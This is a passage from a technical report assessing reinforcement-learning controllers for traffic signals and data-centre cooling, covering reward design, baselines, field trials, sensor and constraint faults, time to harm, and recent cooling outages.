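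Some learned controllers only keep the current phase or move to the next, which allows fine control but can make the signals switch erratically. Others pick any phase, which is more flexible but can break the order that drivers expect. A controller can also set the length of each green directly, but the cycles then tend to vary a lot. Huang and colleagues prefer to adjust the previous cycle's green. In their example, the change is 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds in either direction, so the controller can respond quickly to a surge and still make small corrections in steady traffic. They regard a fixed order of phases as essential for safety, but that is too strict for American practice, where actuated controllers routinely skip a phase that nobody is waiting for.

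The reward is usually the negative of the queue length, the delay or the pressure. Queues are the easiest to measure. Delay is closer to what road users care about, but calculating it requires each vehicle's waiting time. Pressure also accounts for traffic on the roads beyond the junction. In its simplest form, the pressure of a movement is the number of vehicles waiting to make it minus the number already on the road they would enter. The pressure of a phase is the sum of the pressures of its movements. MaxPressure, a well-known rule that involves no learning, gives the green to the phase with the highest pressure.

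Suppose 50 vehicles are waiting at a four-arm junction where people drive on the right. The western exit already holds 13 vehicles, the eastern 7, the northern 2 and the southern 1.

| Phase | Vehicles waiting | Vehicles on the exits | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west through (green now) | 14 + 10 | 13 + 7 | 4 |
| North–south through | 8 + 7 | 1 + 2 | 12 |
| East–west left turns | 2 + 4 | 1 + 2 | 3 |
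| North–south left turns | 3 + 2 | 7 + 13 | −15 |

A rule that served the longest queue would keep the east–west signal green, where 24 vehicles are waiting. MaxPressure would change to north–south, because vehicles from the east have almost no room on the road ahead.

MaxPressure in this form ignores the time lost in changing phase. A learned controller can allow for it, because lost time lowers the reward. Suppose the next decision is 20 seconds away, each lane releases one vehicle every two seconds, nobody else arrives, and the western exit has room for three more vehicles. If the controller keeps the present phase, 3 vehicles leave from the east and 10 from the west, so 37 remain. If it changes phase, the yellow and red clearance take 5 seconds, and each north–south lane releases 7 vehicles in the remaining 15, so 36 remain. If the reward is minus the queue, changing earns −36 and keeping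 the phase earns −37, so changing is better. If the clearance took 7 seconds, each lane would release only 6 vehicles, and changing would earn −38, so keeping the phase would be better.

A trained controller's network estimates the value of each action from experience rather than doing this arithmetic. The estimate includes later rewards, which here favour changing the signal, because after another 20 seconds of east–west green the western approach would be empty and the eastern one still blocked.

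*FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also counts vehicles that its simulator expects to reach the junction soon. In the paper's example, this raises the pressure from 2 to 5, so a controller that counts only the vehicles present may badly underestimate the pressure when a group is about to arrive.

### Side streets and pedestrians

A reward based on total delay can leave a side street waiting for a very long time. For example, a vehicle might arrive every two seconds on the main road while a single car waits on the side street. Letting that car go stops the main road for about 20 seconds, made up of 10 seconds of green for the side street and two signal changes of 5 seconds each. Ten vehicles arrive on the main road in that time and wait 10 seconds on average, which adds roughly 100 vehicle-seconds of delay. Keeping the car waiting adds only one vehicle-second of delay per second.

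The outcome then depends on how far ahead the controller plans. With a decision every five seconds and a discount factor γ of 0.9, later rewards fade so quickly that its effective horizon is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 seconds. Over that horizon, giving one waiting car a green carries a penalty of 100 and a benefit of 50, so the car keeps waiting. A second car makes the penalty and benefit about equal, and when a third arrives, the signal turns green for all three. If a car arrives every five minutes, the first driver waits ten minutes.

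Raising γ to 0.99 extends the horizon to 500 seconds, and the car gets its green at once. But rewards further ahead are harder to predict, which makes training slower and less stable, and a busier main road could leave the car waiting again. Another repair is to penalise the square of each wait, so that one driver who has waited 100 seconds counts as much as 100 drivers who have waited 10 seconds each. This requires working detectors, because a failed detector that reports a vehicle continuously would look like a driver whose wait never ends, and would soon dominate the reward.

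A limit outside the reward is more dependable. If the local controller had a maximum green of 60 seconds, the driver on the side street would wait little more than a minute, whatever the policy had learned. A fixed cycle that includes every phase also limits the wait, but some green time goes unused. It is probably best to use the reward to reduce average delay and to set the longest acceptable wait as a hard limit.

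Pedestrians are worse off than side-street drivers if the reward counts only vehicles, because people waiting at the kerb then have no effect on it, however many there are. The crossing described earlier, with 7 seconds of walk signal and 17 seconds to clear 60 feet, would only lower the reward whenever it held up traffic. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) criticises most existing work for leaving out pedestrians, who are present at the great majority of urban junctions. It compares 30 reward functions on a simulated junction in Greater Manchester.

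The controller has to count pedestrians to include them in the reward. A push button registers the same request for one person as for twenty, so a fair count needs cameras or similar sensors. The city should decide how much a pedestrian's time is worth relative to a driver's, and the supplier should not hide that choice in the settings.

An overall average can hide all of these problems, so a buyer should ask for results by movement. Kwesiga and colleagues report these for their simulated junction. Average delay was 11 to 32% lower than under optimised actuated control, depending on the movement, so the controller does not seem to have reduced delay for some vehicles by increasing it for others.

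### Neighbouring junctions that learn together

The traffic that reaches one junction depends on the signals at neighbouring junctions. When the controllers there are also learning, the same action in the same state brings different results at different stages of training, and a controller may adapt to a pattern that then disappears. It is also hard to tell which junction's decision shortened a queue.

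A single controller for the whole network would avoid the first problem but would have too many combined actions to choose from. With eight phase pairs at each junction, five junctions give 8⁵ = 32,768 combined actions, and ten give more than a billion.

Huang and colleagues use a common compromise in which one critic uses data from all five junctions during training to estimate how each action affects the whole road, while in operation each junction's actor uses only data from its own and adjacent junctions. The amount of data per junction therefore stays about the same as the network grows. Average travel time in the busy hour was 243 seconds when each actor used data from only its own junction, 231 seconds when it also used its neighbours' data, and 256 seconds when it used data from the whole network. However, the whole-network version was the fastest of the three in quiet traffic. More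 data does not reliably help, perhaps because there is also more to learn from the same amount of training.

Another design, summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026), relies more on neighbouring junctions' queues than on their signals. Each controller takes account of congestion up to three junctions upstream, giving less weight to more distant queues. In a simulation of 12 junctions, vehicles spent a total of 1,878 hours in the network, 18% less than the 2,303 hours under the city's own signal plan.

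### How the baseline changes a simulated gain

The improvement reported in a simulation depends heavily on which controller the learned one is compared with. At a single simulated junction, the controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* significantly outperformed both fixed-time and actuated control. But gains over actuated control can be modest. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) report 4.9 to 19.9% less delay at different times of day. Despite the paper's title, the corridor was a computer model calibrated with traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida.

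The simulations in *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allow a stricter comparison because they include MaxPressure. The Traffic-R1 model is a small language model trained with reinforcement learning to choose signal phases. CoLight and Advanced-CoLight are earlier reinforcement-learning controllers. The table gives the average travel time in one test, which used traffic data from 12 junctions in Jinan, China.

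| Control | Travel time | Against fixed-time | Against MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 453 s | | +65% |
| MaxPressure | 274 s | −39% | |
| CoLight, trained on this network | 272 s | −40% | −1% |
| CoLight, trained on another network | 472 s | +4% | +72% |
| Advanced-CoLight, trained on this network | 247 s | −45% | −10% |
| Traffic-R1, trained on another network | 270 s | −40% | −1% |

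A one-line formula achieved nearly all of CoLight's 40% gain. When CoLight was trained on a different road network, it did worse than the fixed-time plan. Traffic-R1 handled the change of network far better, which is its main attraction, but it beat MaxPressure by only 1 to 7% across the five tests. Zou and colleagues also state that Traffic-R1 outperforms controllers trained specifically for the test networks, but Advanced-CoLight had shorter travel times in three of the five tests.

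MaxPressure also has an advantage in simulated tests, because the simulator supplies exact vehicle counts on every approach and exit, which few streets have the detectors to measure. A city should therefore compare a learned controller with the best conventional control its existing detectors allow, after an engineer has retuned that control.

### Reinforcement learning on the street

Most field experiments with reinforcement learning on roads have involved automated vehicles, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024). For signals, VivaCity, a British maker of traffic sensors, has the longest public history. ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control* dates the company's first AI-controlled junction, on Manchester's Inner Ring Road, to January 2020 and two adjacent ones to the middle of that year. In *Assessment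 of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and Knutins (2020), two of whom worked for VivaCity, confirm that the research went on to manage real traffic. The company planned to reach 20 junctions by the end of 2021. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public digital-infrastructure programme, later reported 15 junctions in Greater Manchester over four years.

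VivaCity's best figure comes from a simulation of six junctions, in which vehicles waited 45% less than under actuated control. Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* gives that result and an early one from live running, a 30% cut in average journey times on key routes during the hours when the system controlled the signals. Elsewhere, VivaCity reports a 23% saving in journey times through a junction in real-world trials. Both live figures are given without naming the type of control that was replaced, so a city with good actuated control can't tell from them what to expect. British signal controllers normally enforce minimum greens and clearance times themselves, whatever commands a central program sends.

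A later pilot in Cambridge compared VivaCity's system with a demanding baseline, MOVA8, which engineers had recently recalibrated. MOVA8 is a version of a British system that uses detector data to decide when to end each green. VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, told Connecting Cambridgeshire that journey times for motor traffic were "similar". He claimed that VivaCity's system was better at detecting pedestrians and cyclists, which would let a city give them priority without slowing drivers. A supplier has no reason to understate its product's benefits, so this is good evidence that drivers gained little at that site. It also suggests that much of the saving in Manchester may have come from replacing weaker control, although the junctions differ and VivaCity has not published enough to test this.

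Peer-reviewed street trials from 2025 and 2026 are very rare. Zou and colleagues published the clearest one, a trial of Traffic-R1, in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It covered ten connected junctions, 600 to 800 metres apart, in the business district of a large, unnamed Chinese city. For six weeks, control alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and the operators who normally set the signals by hand. During weekday evening peaks, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 (9.3%) and the longest queue from 50.3 to 48.1 (4.4%). The operators' daily work fell from over two hours to about half an hour.

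Alternating weeks is a sound design, but six weeks contain at most 15 evening peaks for each type of control, and the researchers give no range of uncertainty. They report the benefit relative to manual control, so a city with actuated signals may not see the same benefit. Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with PCITECH, a technology company.

Traffic-R1 also had less control than the phrase "now manages signals" in the paper's abstract implies. For ordinary traffic, a separate program forecast the next day's flows from 30 days of data, and Traffic-R1 used the forecast to draw up a timing plan, which traffic authority staff approved before use. The model adjusted signals in real time only during incidents, under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues explain that safety rules made direct control infeasible. Regulations also required a pedestrian phase in the morning and evening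 peaks. The trial therefore shows that the model can write daily plans at least as good as the operators' manual control, but it gives little evidence of how a learned controller would behave if it chose every phase by itself.

### Systems sold as AI, and one open experiment

The five systems in the next table use another method or do not disclose theirs. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) reports the Chattanooga trial, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports the San Anselmo result. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) gives the Haidian figures. The same newspaper covered the Chaoyang agents in August 2026 and Amap's system in November.

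| Place | Junctions | Compared with | Length of test | Result | Decided outside the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattanooga, Tennessee | 4 | Existing plan, in the weeks before and after | 4 days, 2 hours a day | Delay about 23% lower from noon to 1 p.m. | Everything except the splits |
| San Anselmo, California | 1 | Not stated | Not stated; live since August 2025 | About 30% less time in traffic | Which signal plans are allowable |
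| Haidian, Beijing | 19 live, 13 measured | Apparently fixed-time | Not stated | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% | Not stated |
| Chaoyang, Beijing | 62 | Not stated | Not stated; live since June 2026 | Delay at least 15% lower at main junctions | Not stated |
| Chaoyang, Fengtai and other parts of Beijing (Amap) | Nearly 100 | Apparently preset plans | Not stated | Stopped time 19.4% lower | Traffic police receive the timings as suggestions |

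Chattanooga's program is the best documented, although it has the weakest claim to be called AI. It used model-predictive control to revise the splits every few minutes, while engineers watched through cameras and restored the old plan after each session. It ran for only eight hours in total, and the estimated benefit depends on the data source. Hourly data from the navigation company TomTom show that delay in the hour after noon fell by about 23% on average, whichever week is used as the baseline. More detailed tracks from individual vehicles show a 45% reduction over the same four days. Estimated energy use in that hour fell by only 1 to 5%.

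The system in San Anselmo runs traffic simulations up to ten times a second and selects the best timing from a set of allowable plans. This is a model-based search, and the government's summary gives no indication that the system uses reinforcement learning. The summary also reports that drivers saved a combined 91 hours but does not give the period, and that saving would be substantial over a day but trivial over a year. The 30% figure suggests that the junction improved, but it cannot be used to forecast results elsewhere.

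In Haidian, a large AI model analyses the traffic, and the system can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. It lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when the junction is congested. In July 2026, Beijing Daily described the 13 measured junctions as the city's first use of a large AI model for signals. That description does not show how the developers trained the model. The newspaper contrasts the system with conventional lights whose timings stay the same all day. If the 13 junctions had such lights before, the baseline was weaker than ordinary fixed-time control, which changes plans during the day. The rise in speed and the fall in the congestion index are probably much the same improvement measured in two ways, because a 21% rise in speed shortens a journey by 17%.

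Amap, a Chinese navigation service, uses data from drivers' phones to tell the traffic police how to change signal timings. At one junction, stopped time fell by 28.9% after traffic from one direction got a separate green. An engineer could make that change without AI. A before-and-after comparison like this combines the benefit of continuous adjustment with the benefit of repairing an old plan, which a city could get from an ordinary retiming.

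The agents that Qianfang Technology supplies in Chaoyang may have a similar advantage. On a round trip along Chaoyang Road, past 58 signals, off-peak stops fell from 18 or 19 to 7 or 8. Conventional coordination has long aimed to reduce stops too, by setting offsets so that vehicles meet one green after another. Only a comparison with a well-coordinated plan would show how much the agents contributed.

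### Detectors and communications outside the simulator

A simulator provides the position of every vehicle, but a controller on a real street relies on detectors that miss some vehicles. In the worked example above, if a camera missed the 13 vehicles on the western exit, the calculated east–west pressure would rise from 4 to 17. The controller would then keep the east–west signal green for a queue that could not move.

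*The Real Deal* (2022), a review by Rex Chen, Fei Fang and Norman Sadeh, lists uncertain detection, unreliable communications, compliance and the mix of road users among the main obstacles to deployment. Wang and colleagues had problems with both detection and communications in Chattanooga. Their fish-eye cameras gave a clear view only close to the junction, so they used the camera at one junction to view the road towards the next. They tried several detection zones in each lane and kept those that gave plausible readings. Where no zone was good enough, they entered a constant based on past observations, so the program could not respond to the day's actual queues on those roads.

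Their data also arrived late. To prevent oscillation, the program averaged the previous five minutes and waited another four minutes after each change. A policy trained to make decisions every few seconds on instant data would face quite different conditions. It would also rely on the camera feed, the link to the cloud, the program itself and the server that passes commands to the junction. If each of these four worked 99% of the time and failed independently, all four would work at once about 96% of the time. For the rest, nearly an hour a day, the junction would depend on whatever timings remained in the local controller.

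Traffic also changes in ways that training may not cover. When Huang and colleagues trained controllers only on busy traffic with unvarying turning patterns, the controllers moved quiet traffic slightly more slowly than a fixed-time plan did. Together with the weak baselines, these differences are enough to explain how a 30 or 40% gain in simulation could become a small one on the street. They do not show that it always will, because nobody has published results for the same controller in both settings against the same well-tuned baseline.

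### Why the cooling record is stronger

The best cooling trial, BCOOLER's, had three strengths that no street trial combines: direct control, a well-tuned baseline on alternate days, and about three months of operation at each site. Traffic-R1's trial also alternated between the system and a baseline, but the baseline was manual control, and staff approved the system's ordinary plans. VivaCity's pilot in Cambridge had a strong baseline, but the only public result is a one-word description from the chief executive. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre also have no published equivalent on the street.

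Measurement accounts for part of the gap. A meter records all the electricity that a chiller plant uses, whereas most estimates of traffic delay come from a sample of vehicles. In Chattanooga, estimates from two samples differed by a factor of two. Drivers also respond to the signals. A faster junction can attract traffic from parallel streets, so delay at the junction may rise while delay across the area falls, or the reverse.

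In another respect, traffic trials should be easier than cooling trials. A chiller plant can take hours to settle after a change of controller, but a junction outside heavy congestion settles within a few signal cycles. A city could switch between a learned controller and retuned actuated control every day for several months and lose very little data to settling. The evidence from real streets is therefore weak at least as much because of what suppliers and cities have chosen to measure and publish as because of any difficulty in running the trials.

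## How learned controllers fail and how fast harm follows

A learned controller can do harm even when its software runs as designed, because it may be acting on a wrong reading, a wrong forecast or a reward that leaves something out. Its log can therefore look normal. The table lists six kinds of fault. Most of the cooling examples come from Luo and colleagues, who described BCOOLER's problems in unusual detail.

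| Fault | Usual cause | Sign in the data | Cooling plant | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, stuck or drifting sensor | Ageing, breakage, recalibration | Gaps, flat lines, jumps, neighbouring sensors that disagree | Chiller thermometer 2 °F above the one in the supply pipe | Detector that always reports a vehicle |
| Lost communications | Failed link, server or data feed | Old timestamps; commands that change nothing | Readings missing from a five-minute window | Camera data stop arriving |
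| Distribution shift | New weather, load, equipment or road layout | Readings outside the training range; forecasts that keep erring in one direction | Heat wave, new servers, newly cleaned chiller | Crash or road closure |
| Reward that omits something | Designers scored what was easy to measure | Reward improves while wear or complaints increase | Chillers that start and stop too often | Queue that reaches a motorway |
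| Model that ignores its own actions | Logs in which commands hardly varied | Forecast stays the same when the command changes | BCOOLER's early models | Model trained on one fixed-time plan |
| Conflicting constraints | People add limits one at a time | No command at all, or a sudden return to the old controller | BCOOLER with no permitted action | Pedestrian time longer than the maximum green |

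### Bad readings and lost messages

Luo and colleagues found that their sites' data had gaps, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, readings stuck on one value, and readings in different units from the constraints. A units error is easy to miss because the limit still seems to work. If the limit is 45 °F but the sensor reports in °C, water at 20 °C (68 °F) passes the check because 20 is less than 45. The researchers recalculated some bad readings from other measurements and dropped the rest from the training data. Similar faults came back while BCOOLER was running the plant. Automatic checks caught many of them, but the team noticed others only by watching the controller closely, or after the plant had gone back to its old rules.

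Drift is slower and harder to see. In one case, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one while the error stayed the same. If a technician later corrected the chiller's thermometer, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit.

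Daily retraining might not quickly correct for a recalibrated sensor. A day adds about 300 examples to the roughly 10,000 from a month of operation, so after one day only about 3% of the data would reflect the new calibration. Maintenance staff should warn whoever runs the controller before recalibrating a sensor. Drift in the pipe thermometer would be worse, because the controller and the record of its violations both depend on that instrument.

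Missing readings can also give the controller false information. When a measurement was missing from the current five-minute window, BCOOLER's software could fill the gap with an earlier value from within a set look-back period. This is sensible for a short gap, but during a longer one the controller would receive a steady temperature while the real one changed. An installer should therefore ask how old a reading can be before the controller must stop using it.

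Comparing a vehicle detector's count with the share of time a vehicle is over it helps to expose bad detectors. Both rise as traffic builds up, but once the road is congested, the count falls while the share of time keeps rising. In Chattanooga, Wang and colleagues plotted the two measurements against each other for their camera detection zones and chose zones where the points formed a clear curve of this shape.

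Someone who tampers with sensor inputs can cause any of these faults deliberately, and may keep the false readings plausible. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a review for the data-centre body Uptime Institute, warn that security risks are growing as operators connect their computing systems to their plant. Checking important readings against an independent instrument helps against tampering and ordinary faults, provided no single person or fault can affect both readings.

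### Conditions and goals missing from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Some of it comes from changes in the plant. A chiller loses efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up in its heat exchangers, then regains it at once when somebody cleans them. During BCOOLER's trial, engineers also made several changes to the software that passes its commands to the equipment. A three-month trial also leaves out most of a year's weather.

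Server load may become a bigger source of shift. In 2022, Luo and colleagues described cooling demand in Google's data centres as fairly stable. But sites that train AI models repeatedly stop and restart their runs to deal with failed components, according to Donnellan and colleagues. A controller that learned from steadier servers would have little experience of the resulting swings in load.

If a crash blocks the exit from a junction, the road beyond it empties. A traffic-signal controller that scores pressure, the number of vehicles waiting minus the number on the road ahead, may then count 20 waiting and none ahead, and give a long green to a queue that cannot move.

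Training a controller on disruptions can help it handle them. HEP Journals' *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (2026) describes simulations in which selected roads lost 25, 50 or 75% of their capacity. In one severe case, the learned controller reduced the network's total performance shortfall, added up until traffic settled again, by 67% compared with fixed-time control and by 24% compared with a conventional method that adapts to demand on each approach. This controller was trained for disruptions, so the result is no reason to trust one trained only on normal traffic.

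The same study shows how much the choice of reward matters. When the researchers rewarded the controller only for reducing total travel cost, the accumulated loss rose 18%, from 4.71 to 5.55. Travel cost was a reasonable but imperfect substitute for what they wanted to reduce.

A reward based on energy use does not account for wear on the machines. BCOOLER therefore had one rule that chillers could not start or stop more than once every two hours, and another that they had to share the running time over several weeks. Without such limits, a controller that saved a little power by constantly switching chillers on and off would appear to perform well.

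Side streets and pedestrians are the obvious omissions from a junction's reward, but queues reaching the motorway were a more dangerous one at the Chattanooga site, where two of the four junctions were at the ends of motorway ramps. The city's engineers did not want such queues, and the researchers kept a camera view of one off-ramp open during the experiment to check for them. A reward based on average delay counts a car stopped on the motorway the same as any other queued car, and leaves it out if the detectors do not reach that far.

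### Models that ignore commands and limits that forbid everything

BCOOLER's early models did not account for some commands, including the number of running chillers. In Luo and colleagues' data, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons and less at 800 tons, but the models' predictions did not change when the researchers changed the number of chillers in the input.

Such a model can disable the safety filter as well as the search for savings. If the predicted water temperature does not depend on the command, every candidate action gets the same prediction, so the filter must either accept them all or reject them all.

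To make the model use the commands, the researchers kept only 50 of the 176 available readings and gave each part of the model only the inputs relevant to its prediction, even though this sometimes increased the average prediction error. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. This was one reason the researchers preferred BCOOLER's own data, although the old controller's logs were about ten times as large. A traffic model could have the same trouble if it learned from a fixed-time plan, in which the same green always comes at the same time of day. It could not separate the effect of the green from that of the hour.

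Conflicting constraints are easier to notice, because the controller stops producing commands. BCOOLER had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and others on future readings. The facility managers had never needed to state their limits so exactly, and some limits depended on values they chose. At some steps, no action satisfied every constraint, so the plant's rule-based controller took over. The researchers worked with Trane to find the conflicting limits.

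A small change can cause such a clash. Suppose a chiller's setpoint is 47 °F and may move by at most 1 °F per step. If a manager lowers the maximum to 45 °F, every value reachable in the next step, from 46 to 48 °F, is above the limit. Before a limit is tightened, somebody should check that the plant can get from its present state to a permitted one.

A heat wave could have the same effect without anyone changing the settings. In unfamiliar weather, the networks' predictions are likely to differ more from one another, so the filter rejects more candidates when the chillers are near full capacity and the real margin is already small. The controller may therefore hand the plant back to the fallback rules when it is hardest for them to run.

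If pedestrians need 24 seconds to cross but the maximum green is 20 seconds, then between the 20th and 24th seconds the controller can neither continue the green nor end it without breaking a rule. American signal controllers avoid this deadlock by giving the pedestrian crossing time priority over the maximum green, and a learned controller's software needs the same order of priority.

Constraints can also be too tight even when they leave the controller some actions to choose from. The researchers compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller and found several actions that the old controller had taken but BCOOLER was not allowed to take. The plant was using more energy than necessary, although nothing had failed.

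### How fast a server hall heats up

Time to harm is the time from a fault to damage, injury or loss of service if nobody acts. For a server hall that has lost all cooling, a simple estimate assumes that the air absorbs all the heat:

rate of temperature rise = P / (ρVc)

Here P is the servers' heat output, V the volume of air, ρ its density (about 1.2 kg per cubic metre) and c its specific heat (about 1.0 kJ per kg per °C). With 500 kW of servers and 1,500 cubic metres of air, the air weighs 1,800 kg and warms by about 0.28 °C a second. A hall that starts at 25 °C would pass the recommended limit of 27 °C in 7 seconds and reach 32 °C in 25 seconds.

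This is an upper bound on the rise in average air temperature, because racks, servers, walls and any water in the cooling coils also absorb heat and soon take up most of it. After five minutes the formula would give an unrealistic air temperature of more than 100 °C. Individual servers can still heat up faster than the average if they draw in their own exhaust.

Simulations and tests give a better idea of the time available. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, an older paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder from the equipment supplier Schneider Electric, reports simulations of two rooms with 400 kW of servers each. Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off*, a trade article, gives simplified estimates for a dense room and a sparse one. In a physical test at Binghamton University in New York, published in 2018, Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues stopped a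 cooling unit's fans while 88 kW of servers kept running at full load. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals due in December 2025, cites measurements on liquid-cooled servers.

| Source | Setting | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 400 kW in about 280 m³, simulated | All cooling | 28 °C at the start, 32 °C after 30 seconds, 37 °C after 5 minutes |
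| Engineered Systems | About 1,600 W per m² of floor | Airflow | Air entering the servers above 38 °C in 30 seconds |
| Engineered Systems | About 540 W per m² of floor | Airflow | Still within the allowable range |
| Tradat and colleagues | 88 kW, cold aisle closed off | Cooling unit's fans | 27 °C at the servers after 20 to 40 minutes |
| ASHRAE | Liquid-cooled servers at full load | Flow of liquid | Servers slow down after about 30 seconds |

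The formula gives 1.2 °C a second for Lin and colleagues' small room. In their simulation, the air warmed by about 0.14 °C a second over the first 30 seconds and about 0.01 °C a second over the last four minutes, as solid objects absorbed more of the heat. They warn that the temperature could easily rise by 5 °C a minute or more at first. At that rate, the 500 kW hall would warm from 25 to 32 °C in under a minute and a half.

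A controller that acts every five minutes cannot protect a hall from a fault this fast. It may take its readings just before the cooling stops, and BCOOLER needed up to a minute to reach each decision. By the next command, Lin and colleagues' small room would be at about 37 °C. In the Binghamton aisle, there would be time for at least three more decisions before the air reached 27 °C. However, the servers there could still draw cool air from under the floor and through the stopped cooling unit, so the test was milder than a complete loss of cooling.

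The estimate from the Binghamton test depends heavily on the choice of sensor. The 20 to 40 minutes come from separate sensors at the server inlets, but the servers' own inlet sensors reached 27 °C in 6 to 9 minutes. In one server model, hot air leaked back through an empty power-supply bay and warmed the built-in sensor, while the processors stayed cooler than its readings implied. A controller that relied on those readings would have reacted too early and could have chosen the wrong remedy. For that model, opening the aisle doors appeared to help according to the built-in sensor, but the separate sensors showed that it cut the time to 27 °C from 40 minutes to 14.

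Overheating servers usually slow down before the heat destroys them, so the first harm is lost computing. ASHRAE reports that air-cooled rooms typically allow at least one minute without cooling, and often several, before servers have to slow down. Liquid-cooled servers allow about 30 seconds, but that figure comes from machines rated at no more than 160 W. Newer machines may allow even less time, and ASHRAE wants tests with up to 1,000 W per chip. Liquid can also leak, and NVIDIA (2026) describes preset responses that can stop computing work and shut off power and cooling to the affected racks.

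Most mistakes by a learned controller would cause a partial loss of cooling. If cooling in the 500 kW hall fell 10% short, the surplus heat would be 50 kW and the air could warm by at most 1.7 °C a minute. The air would take at least four minutes to warm from 25 to 32 °C, and probably much longer. This leaves time for an alarm and a simpler controller to deal with many errors in fan speed or water temperature.

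Switching off a chiller is more serious, because cancelling the command does not restore cooling immediately. In Lin and colleagues' larger room, a power failure stopped all the cooling. A generator restored the fans and pumps after one minute, but the chiller took 12 minutes to restart, and the air did not return to an acceptable temperature until about 17 minutes after the failure. An installer therefore needs to know the restart time of every machine the controller can switch off.

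### How fast a junction becomes dangerous

Conflicting greens can cause a crash within seconds. A car at 30 mph covers 44 feet a second and crosses a 70-foot junction in 1.6 seconds. If the cross street gets a green as the car enters, a remote operator cannot react in time. A learned controller that only requests phases cannot create conflicting greens by itself, because the local controller would have to accept an illegal request and the signal monitor would have to miss the conflict.

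Poor signal timing usually causes harm over minutes or hours. If the controller gives an approach so little green time that five more vehicles arrive each minute than leave, 150 vehicles will be waiting after half an hour, and drivers will have lost nearly 40 vehicle-hours. The delay matters, but staff have time to notice it and restore the old plan.

That time can be much shorter depending on where the queue forms. At 25 feet per vehicle, the same queue grows by 125 feet a minute and fills a single-lane, 1,000-foot motorway off-ramp in eight minutes. After that, drivers at motorway speed may meet stationary cars. A timing error that would only delay drivers on a city street can cause a serious crash at a ramp, so an installer should work out the time to harm for each approach.

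### The causes of real outages

On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. The outage lasted more than ten hours. The site's owner, CyrusOne, said staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Bloomberg, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose. CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually led several chillers to fail. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because it expected a short outage, based on the information it had.

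Donnellan and colleagues place the outage in their most severe class. Neither they nor Bloomberg mention a learned controller. Such a controller could not have drained the towers, and it might have controlled the plant poorly once the plant no longer responded as its model predicted.

Other recent cooling failures have had various causes. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) describe how a fault in a backup power unit stopped all three sets of chillers and water pumps. The computer room overheated and staff began to shut machines down. The laboratory did not yet know why all three sets had stopped. ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026) reports that the chillers of a hospital data centre in Portsmouth, England, failed during record heat in June 2026. The hospital had to postpone some appointments and procedures.

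The following month, power and cooling failures disrupted a Google Cloud zone in the Netherlands for almost 15 hours, according to ServerNews. On 20 November 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave had a cooling fault and shut down some of its computers to reduce the heat. The company was still investigating when outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026) recorded the incident.

None of these five outages was attributed to a learned controller, but the explanations for Google and CoreWeave are too general to rule one out. Google has used learned cooling control in several data centres, but "power and cooling" is too vague to identify what was running the plant in the Netherlands. Five cases are also too few to establish that no public incident has ever been traced to a learned controller.

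In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 92% of respondents called human error at least a minor contributor to their significant outages. Failure to follow procedures was the most common form, cited by 59% in a related question. A fair comparison therefore has to count the errors of staff and rules as well as those of the learned controller. But a learned controller also adds procedures that staff can fail to follow, such as reporting a recalibrated sensor.

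There is even less evidence about traffic signals. Donnellan and colleagues track outages of data centres and IT services, so their figures do not show how often signals fail. The eight hours of operation in Chattanooga are far too few to measure how often a rare fault occurs. This evidence cannot show whether learned controllers make signal failures more or less common.

### What a lack of reports can show

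Uptime Institute rates the accuracy of public outage reports as poor. Its collection for 2025 contains 122 outages, mostly large failures that affected well-known services. It leaves out the smallest outages, and some of those it includes have no disclosed cause. If a learned controller overheated a room, the operator might well report only a cooling failure, because the published categories of cause have no separate entry for learned control.

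Safeguards also keep a controller's mistakes out of such records. Whenever BCOOLER ran out of permitted actions, the old rules took over and the building still had cooling. Each of these events is useful evidence of a fault in the controller, but none was an outage, so suppliers' logs of rejected commands and returns to the fallback controller would be more informative than a search of the news.

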